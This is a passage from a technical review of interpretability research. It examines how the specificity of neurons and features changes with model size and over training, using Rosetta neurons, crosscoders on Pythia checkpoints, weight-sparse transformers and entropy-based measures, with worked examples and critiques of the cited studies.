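The power law is only a weak test of the model, because any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of β. The measured exponents require β to be between about 1.4 and 2, and nobody has measured β separately. The quantization model allows one rough check, if a feature's importance is proportional to how often it is used. The loss exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured in Pythia, 0.083, implies a β of 1.083, so the number of Rosetta neurons would grow as N^0.92. The exponent of 0.35 that Liu and colleagues cite for Chinchilla implies N^0.74, which is much closer to the observed range.

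The limit in step 3 is also questionable because it applies to the whole network, so a single neuron can use any amount of the total. In the example with a cutoff of 100, the ten most important features use more than nine tenths of the total. The top feature's isolation can keep growing in proportion to N only if its neuron's variance does too.

If each neuron's variance had a fixed maximum instead, the top features would reach it and leave the rest of the budget to less important ones. The sum in step 5 would then be proportional to r₀ rather than r₀^β. The number of Rosetta neurons would grow in proportion to N, and their share would stop falling. The predicted power law therefore depends on a few neurons being extremely active.

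Dravid and colleagues checked their mathematics by simulating pairs of networks and running the same matching procedure on them. The number of matches grew with nearly the predicted exponent for values of β from 1.5 to 3. Because they built the simulated activations from the isolation scores that the model predicts, the simulation supports using matching to detect isolated features but doesn't show that real networks allocate neurons this way.

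### Testing the polarization effect

The polarization effect is a more informative prediction, because the researchers could test it with measurements other than the number of matches. For language models, they looked at which tokens a neuron makes more likely. They calculated the cosine between the neuron's output weights and the output direction of every token in the vocabulary, then measured the excess kurtosis of these cosines:

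excess kurtosis = mean of ((cosine − mean cosine) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few tokens have values far from the rest. If 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 lie ten standard deviations from the others, it is nearly 8. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average excess kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed close to zero.

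Some of the reported difference in kurtosis may arise just because larger models are wider. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size at width d, so a fixed cosine stands out more in a wider model. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.2 with 50 tokens and behaves like a random direction for the other 49,950. Its excess kurtosis is about 0.7 at the width of Pythia-160M (768) and about 28 at the width of Pythia-12B (5,120), even though its cosine with the 50 tokens is the same. A random neuron's excess kurtosis is near zero at both widths.

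High kurtosis doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic either, since the 50 tokens could come from two unrelated topics. A neuron can also detect one concept precisely and pass the result to a later layer without favouring any particular token.

In vision models, Dravid and colleagues found that the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. They gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where the neuron responded, and counted the neuron as monosemantic if GPT-5.4 judged that a single visual feature explained all 20. At each model size, they tested five groups of 100 Rosetta neurons and five groups of 100 others. The pattern held in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of image-recognition models, and in the image generators.

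To validate the judge, the researchers tested how well it predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But five of those images came from the neuron's strongest activations and five from its weaker half, so the test was easy, like the one Zimmermann and colleagues used at first. The test also covered only one small OpenCLIP model, so it doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate for neurons in larger models.

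Selection could also produce part of the rise for Rosetta neurons. Suppose specificity has the same bell-shaped distribution in every model, and matching picks the most specific neurons. If it picks the top 10% in a small model and the top 2% in a large one, the average for the matched neurons rises from 1.75 to 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The average for the other neurons would also rise slightly, because they would include more of the fairly specific ones. The decline that Dravid and colleagues report for the other vision neurons is therefore stronger evidence of a real change than the rise for Rosetta neurons.

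### Which concepts get their own neuron

In larger Pythia models, Rosetta neurons respond more often to specialised text. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most and compared the mix of text types in them with the mix in the whole text. As models grew, code and mathematics made up more of these passages, and general prose and conversation made up less. Randomly chosen neurons outside the Rosetta group showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the shift wasn't due to more code in the larger models' training data. This fits Huang and colleagues' evidence that larger models retain rarer features.

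One neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues ranked functions written in six programming languages by how strongly they activated this neuron, then selected the top-ranked code, taking as much as there was JavaScript in the collection. The selection matched the JavaScript code with an F1 of 0.98. Another neuron in the same layer also responded to JavaScript but, unlike the first, had no match in the other model they compared. Selecting code with this neuron gave an F1 of only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This comparison covers just two neurons, but it shows how specific a single neuron in a large model can be.

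### More specific neurons, but a smaller share

If the vision results are right, the typical neuron can become less specific while the number of specific neurons increases. The hypothetical figures below use the exponent of 0.6:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Rosetta neurons | 4,000 | 42,000 |
| Monosemantic share of Rosetta neurons | 60% | 80% |
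| Monosemantic share of other neurons | 40% | 30% |
| Monosemantic neurons in total | 16,800 | 621,000 |
| Monosemantic share of all neurons | 42% | 31% |

The large model has 37 times as many monosemantic neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the total. This could explain why averages over neurons and sparse probes suggest different trends. An average explanation score, such as the one Bills and colleagues used, depends mostly on the less specific neurons, which are the majority. A sparse probe uses only the best neurons for a concept, so it works better when there are more specific neurons to choose from. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, larger models needed fewer neurons on average.

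### Training neurons to be specific

The relation between size and specificity may depend on training. Dravid and colleagues found no clear growth in Rosetta neurons with model size in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps middle-layer activations similar to those from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that this constraint changed how the neurons encode features, but they haven't tested this.

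Guide Labs, a company that develops language models designed to be interpretable, trains models to use a fixed library of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. They added a module just before the model's output that divides the final activation into three parts:

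activation = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from the library, and the model learns the discovered ones on its own. Training teaches the model to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, and keep the known and discovered parts distinct. The module holds 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, the company's largest model of this kind.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims that these models become easier to interpret as they grow. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept the two parts more distinct. Training on more text mainly brought the words a concept promotes closer to its human label. When the company modelled parameters and training tokens separately, its formulas explained 62% to 94% of the variation in these measures.

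These results concern the added module, so they don't show whether neurons in the earlier layers become more specific. Larger models usually do better at whatever their training rewards, and this training directly rewards detecting and separating concepts. The library is also the same at every size, so the results can't show whether larger models learn more concepts overall. They suggest that a larger model can encode a given list of concepts at least as clearly as a smaller one when it is trained to keep them separate.

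*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) includes an independent test of Steerling-8B that set the model's concept activations to chosen values. It concludes that interventions like this could not correct language models' errors, so a clearly labelled concept may still be of little use for changing what the model does.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, change the neurons more directly. They force most of a model's weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons would require more connections, so this limit discourages spreading it over more neurons than necessary.

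They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without making the model's predictions too inaccurate, and called what remained a circuit. In the quotation mark circuit, one neuron detected that a string had opened, and another distinguished single from double quotes. On average, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

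This ratio overstates how much more local the code is, because it counts connections rather than neurons. If ten units feed into ten others, an ordinary model normally has 100 connections between them, while a sparse model might have only 15. Gao and colleagues also found that some units in their circuits weren't monosemantic across the whole training distribution. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives further evidence that the method makes models simpler. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

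When Gao and colleagues made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted code better and their circuits became smaller. Each neuron in the wider models had fewer connections on average, so adding neurons can make the encoding more local with this kind of training. The researchers have had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The two smallest Pythia models in Biderman and colleagues' comparison have about that many parameters, excluding embeddings.

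## How do the number of concepts and their spread change during training?

A larger model has more units and may also have learned more, so comparing models of different sizes mixes two effects. Following one model through training keeps the number of units fixed. If the model learns to encode more concepts, the bookkeeping identity implies that, on average, each unit must help encode more of them or each concept must use fewer units.

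A crosscoder can follow features through training because it learns one dictionary from several checkpoints at once. Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint wouldn't be enough, because entry 512 in one SAE's dictionary doesn't correspond to entry 512 in the next, and two SAEs can learn different features even from the same activations.

### Matching features between checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, built crosscoders for two Pythia models. For each token of text, the crosscoder receives the activation aₜ from every checkpoint t and handles them in two steps:

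1. The encoder combines all the checkpoints to give each entry a single strength, fᵢ = σ(Σₜ eᵢₜ · aₜ + bᵢ), where σ sets weak values to zero.
2. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, with its own direction dᵢₜ for entry i. The reconstruction is âₜ = cₜ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢₜ, where cₜ is a constant.

Training minimises

loss = Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ‖dᵢₜ‖)

where Ω is a function that penalises active entries. Because all checkpoints share the strengths fᵢ, an entry has to respond to the same inputs throughout training. Its direction can change from one checkpoint to the next, and so can the direction's length, ‖dᵢₜ‖, which serves as the measure of how strong the feature is at that checkpoint.

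Suppose an entry has strength 1 on French text, but the model has no French feature yet at step 500. If the entry's direction had length 1 at that checkpoint, the decoder would add a French component that the real activation lacks. This would raise the squared error by 1 and add to the sparsity penalty. Training therefore shrinks the direction's length to almost zero at step 500 and lets it grow at later checkpoints.

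Ge and colleagues checked this measure by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when an entry was active. On average, the probes' error correlated at −0.87 with the length of the entry's direction. The length is therefore a good guide to how easily a probe can read the feature, but, like probe accuracy, it can be large for a property that an untrained network happens to preserve.

### When features form

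Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, at 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including 20 from before step 10,000. The dictionaries had 98,304 entries for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

Most features followed one of two courses. Some already existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, which is 0.7% of the way through training (about 2 billion tokens), and peaked at various later points. Both models saw the same text in the same order, so the timing may be specific to Pythia's training.

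A crosscoder can find a feature for a particular word at step 0, before the model has learned anything, because a randomly initialized network already gives different tokens different activations. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features existed from the start, which Ge and colleagues link to the role of early layers in representing single tokens.

The loss fell steeply before most of the other features formed. During this period, the models learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and their loss approached the lowest value possible using these statistics alone. A model can therefore improve a great deal without forming many new features, perhaps because predicting from the previous token requires little more than telling tokens apart.

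Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. This only partly fits the quantization model, in which a network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. But a quantum needn't correspond to one feature, so the gradual features may not contradict the model.

Complex features tended to arrive later. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with when the features peaked, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity. The pattern was clearer for specific types of feature in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features, which help the model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

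Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because a feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 checkpoints, or 66%. But the crosscoder is biased towards lasting features. Its dictionary has a limited number of entries, and an entry that reduces the error at 21 checkpoints is usually more useful than one that helps at only two, so the dictionary may miss features that existed briefly.

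Most features changed direction drastically around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to where they had pointed before, and then rotated slowly. A dictionary built only from the final model would therefore miss many features in the first 1,000 steps, which may partly explain why Sawmya and colleagues found so few concepts there in *The Birth of Knowledge*. This doesn't explain the dip they found after step 20,000, though they studied a different model.

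### From features to task performance

Ge and colleagues also estimated which features the smaller model used for three tasks. One was to choose the right verb in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are". They compared each phrase with a version whose subject was singular and calculated

contribution of feature i = (fᵢ on the plural phrase − fᵢ on the singular phrase) × effect of fᵢ on the score

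where the score is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb. If a plural feature has strength 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and each unit of strength raises the score by 0.2, the feature contributes 0.6. In practice, they averaged the effect over several points between the two phrases, because it can change as the feature gets stronger.

Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later, and different ones contributed most at different points in training. For all three tasks, removing a few dozen features destroyed performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it.

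Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this kind of comparison as their main measure. They studied models with about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families, and chose checkpoints by looking for sudden changes in verb agreement accuracy and in the middle layer's activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens (about step 60) to above 90% after 4 billion (about step 2,000). This period includes the point where Ge and colleagues found most features forming.

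They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on three checkpoints at a time. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They called this the indirect effect, IE, and divided it by the total for the three checkpoints:

RelIE at checkpoint t = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

If a feature's effects are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, its scores are also 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and it matters most at the second checkpoint. Some examples from Pythia are:

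| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific text | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on particular words and fragments, but later it relied more on grammatical categories. Features continued to gain and lose importance between 4 and 286 billion tokens, even though accuracy hardly changed, so a model can change how it solves a task while its score stays constant.

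A feature that scores zero may still be present in the model. After 286 billion tokens, the model may still detect compound nouns but no longer use them to choose a verb. The formula also ignores whether the effect is positive or negative, so a feature that helps early and does equally large harm later would get the same score both times.

In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features that mattered early in training were specific to one language, while later ones more often worked across several. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for each language. The overlap dipped slightly for some languages between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose clearly by 341 billion, especially among languages written in the Latin script. Hindi shared fewer features with the others, and most of those it shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

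If separate English, French and Spanish detectors for the same thing merge into one, the model has two fewer features but can still recognise that thing in all three languages. The number of features could therefore fall while the number of concepts on a researcher's list stays the same or rises.

### Why crosscoders don't give a running total

Counting the active entries at each checkpoint would not give the total number of features. All checkpoints share one dictionary, so its size limits how many features the crosscoder can find. Bayazit and colleagues also found more dead entries when their checkpoints were further apart in training, so the number of live entries depends on which checkpoints researchers choose.

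Ge and colleagues used Elhage and colleagues' formula to calculate the share of a dimension that each feature gets, then added up the shares at each checkpoint. The total fell and then rose around step 1,000, eventually reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features from the random network were compressed to make room for new ones.

This total measures how well the features fill the space, not how many there are. It can't exceed the layer's 768 dimensions, whether the layer represents 1,000 features or 100,000. Adding features that overlap with existing ones can even lower it.

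### Counting combinations of inputs

Researchers led by Quanshi Zhang avoid using a dictionary by counting the combinations of input variables, such as words or image patches, that affect a network's output. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "raining cats and dogs". The four words together push a network towards the meaning "heavy rain", and hiding any one of them removes the effect.

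To find such combinations, the researchers hide different sets of variables and record the output each time. If v(T) is the output when only the variables in T are visible, the interaction for a set S is

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For two words, a and b, this becomes

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

Suppose the output is a score for how positive a review is:

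| Visible words | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

The interaction is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3. Adding it to the words' separate effects, −0.5 and 2, gives the full output of −1.5. The same decomposition reproduces the output whichever words are hidden.

Some combinations are simpler to describe with "or". If "disappointing" and "uninspiring" each give an output of −2, and both together also give −2, the formula above produces three interactions of −2, −2 and +2. A single "or" interaction of −2 describes the same outputs. The researchers therefore split the output into an "and" part and an "or" part, choosing the split that minimizes the total strength of all interactions.

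An interaction counts as salient if its strength reaches a threshold. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets the threshold at 3% of the average change in output when all the variables are hidden. Ten variables have 1,023 possible combinations, and typically only a few are salient. An earlier theorem limits the number of salient interactions to the order of n^κ/τ, where n is the number of variables and τ is the threshold. However, estimates of the exponent κ differ: Zhang and colleagues put it between 0.9 and 1.2, and Ren and colleagues between 1.9 and 2.2. For ten variables, n^κ is about 8 to 16 with the lower estimate and 80 to 160 with the higher one, so the theorem doesn't give a usable estimate of the count.

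Both groups followed the interactions through training in image, text and 3D-shape classifiers and found the same course:

1. Before training, most of the strength is in combinations of medium size. Random noise affects all combinations about equally, and there are more of medium size. Ten variables form 252 combinations of five but only ten of one.
2. In the first phase, the medium and large combinations disappear, and the network relies on small ones.
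3. In the second phase, the network gradually learns larger combinations.

Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as a gradual reduction of noise. An interaction among k variables is a sum of 2^k outputs, some with a minus sign. If each output has independent noise with variance σ², the interaction has noise with variance 2^k σ². That is 4σ² for a pair and 1,024σ² for ten variables, so larger combinations become worth learning only when the noise is low. The predicted interaction sizes matched the measured ones well, but the researchers chose the noise level that fitted best at each stage and took the final interactions from the trained network. The theory therefore explains the order in which the network learns combinations but does not predict how many it will learn.

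Zhang and colleagues associate the second phase with overfitting because the gap between training and test loss starts to grow at about the same time. This match is partly by definition, since they used the start of that growth to mark the boundary between the phases. Better evidence comes from examples they deliberately mislabelled, which the networks classified using much larger combinations than they used for ordinary examples.

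The late features in Pythia aren't necessarily a sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers for 512 passes over fairly small datasets, whereas the Pythia models were trained on most of their text only once or twice. A language model also has to combine many words to process ordinary sentences.

This method could count combinations, but the published curves show the total strength of combinations of each size, not their number. A count would also apply to only one input at a time, and the same combination can recur in many inputs. The method relies only on inputs and outputs, so it can't show how many units a network uses for a combination.

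### How much each dimension tells us about a word

Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, studied how training changes the spread of information across a layer's dimensions. They trained small transformers with 64, 128 or 256 dimensions to turn sentences into formal expressions or database queries.

For each dimension, they divided the range of activations into bins of equal width and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. They then averaged four measures over the dimensions:

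- **Information** is the entropy H(Y) of all the activations. Lower entropy means that they are more compressed.
- **Variation** is the entropy that remains when we know a label, such as the token or its part of speech, H(Y | label).
- **Regularity** is the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | label), or how much the label tells us about the activation.
- **Disentanglement** is how little the activations for one label overlap with those for the others, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

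Suppose a dimension has four bins. "Dog" falls equally often in the first two, "cat" falls equally often in the last two, and both words are equally common. The entropy is 2 bits. Once we know the word, 1 bit remains, so variation and regularity are both 1 bit. The words never share a bin, so disentanglement is 1.

In the medium-sized model, the first phase of training lasted about 1,000 steps. Tokens and parts of speech became more distinct, and accuracy on the training data reached its ceiling. In the second phase, the activations slowly became more compressed, and those for the same token in different word pairs (bigrams) became easier to tell apart. Performance on new kinds of sentences began to improve only about 10,000 steps after the first phase and remained low, with the model eventually getting 7.6% of them right on the database task.

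Larger models compressed their activations more per dimension. Tokens and parts of speech overlapped more in larger models, while word pairs overlapped less. Conklin and Smith compare this to Morse code, which has two symbols but needs longer messages than the alphabet. A model with more dimensions can use fewer distinct values in each, which makes its code more resistant to noise.

If tokens overlap more in each dimension, one dimension identifies a token less reliably, and a readout may need more dimensions. In that sense, the larger models' encoding of tokens was more distributed. But the larger models may also have stored more context with each token. "Bank" would then have different activations in "river bank" and "bank account", and its wider range of activations would overlap more with those of other words, even if the model used no more dimensions to identify it.

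The result also depends on the basis. In the earlier example, where "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), both dimensions separate the words, so average disentanglement is 1. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, the words differ only in the first dimension, and the average falls to ½. A difference between small and large models could therefore come partly from how their features line up with the axes.

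*Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin's 2025 thesis, extends the study to larger language models. It uses a new entropy estimate based on the directions of whole activation vectors, or of blocks of 32 dimensions, instead of single dimensions. This estimate can detect clusters that overlap in every dimension but are separate in the full space.

BERT and Pythia-410M both first learned to distinguish tokens and then spent most of training adding context. Late compression appeared in Pythia-410M but not in BERT, so it isn't a necessary part of training.

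The effect of size was also less consistent than in the small models. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the blocks of 32 dimensions became more compressed only in the largest, and the 12B model ended at almost the same level as the 14M model. Word pairs and triples still became more distinct in larger models, as before. The thesis is inconsistent about single tokens: larger Pythia models use less of their space for tokens according to the text, but more according to a figure caption.

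Conklin also compared BERT models that differed only in width or only in depth. Tokens overlapped more as width or depth increased, but word pairs and triples became more distinct only when the models got wider. This fits the idea that extra dimensions reduce interference, which extra layers alone wouldn't do.

### Relearning a concept with different neurons

The neurons that encode a concept can change if training continues after some of them are removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 models trained to find names in text. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other concepts, removed the top half, and retrained the models.

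| F1 for finding names | Original | After removal | After 2 rounds of retraining | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half removed | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DistilGPT2, top half removed | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| DistilGPT2, random half removed | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The models recovered quickly, but the removal wasn't specific to place names. DistilBERT's F1 score fell by 95% on place names and by 96% on all names. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did much more damage than removing the top-ranked half, so the ranking evidently didn't identify the ones that mattered most for the task.

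Before pruning, the neurons in DistilBERT that responded most to place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, the largest share was two layers earlier. Lo and colleagues report a similar shift in DistilGPT2, but that result is uncertain because they give two very different figures for the last layer's share before pruning, 26% and 7%. In GPT-2, the responsive neurons were spread more evenly across the layers after retraining.

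Neurons that took over place names often already responded to something similar. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two rounds of retraining, its strongest responses included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight rounds, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were back among the top five, alongside "Maltese" and "Malaysian". Lo and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons become more polysemantic, acquiring the removed concept while keeping their old ones.

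The bookkeeping identity suggests why this might happen. If half the neurons have to encode the same concepts, with the same number of neurons per concept, each remaining neuron must encode twice as many concepts on average. But the model could also use fewer neurons per concept. Lo and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these cases because it scores each neuron by its rank and counts those above 0.5 as salient, which always selects about half the neurons. The measure can show where the salient neurons are, but not whether a concept uses more or fewer of them.

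### Measuring units per concept over time

There is very little direct evidence on how the number of units per concept changes during training. Crosscoders track directions but do not measure how many neurons are involved, and the entropy measures describe how activations are arranged, not how many units are needed to read out a concept. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to compare models of different sizes, but there seems to be no comparable study across training checkpoints.

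Such a study would avoid some of the problems of comparing models of different sizes. Every checkpoint of a model has the same number of neurons, so later checkpoints don't have the advantage of more candidates. Gurnee and colleagues' shortlist of 1,024 neurons would also cover the same share of a layer each time, if the researchers chose it afresh at each checkpoint.

As with models of different sizes, researchers would have to judge each checkpoint against its own best score, because early checkpoints haven't learned every concept. Testing the untrained network would show how much a probe can read before the model has learned anything. Repeating the search after removing the chosen neurons would show whether training adds redundant copies of a concept.
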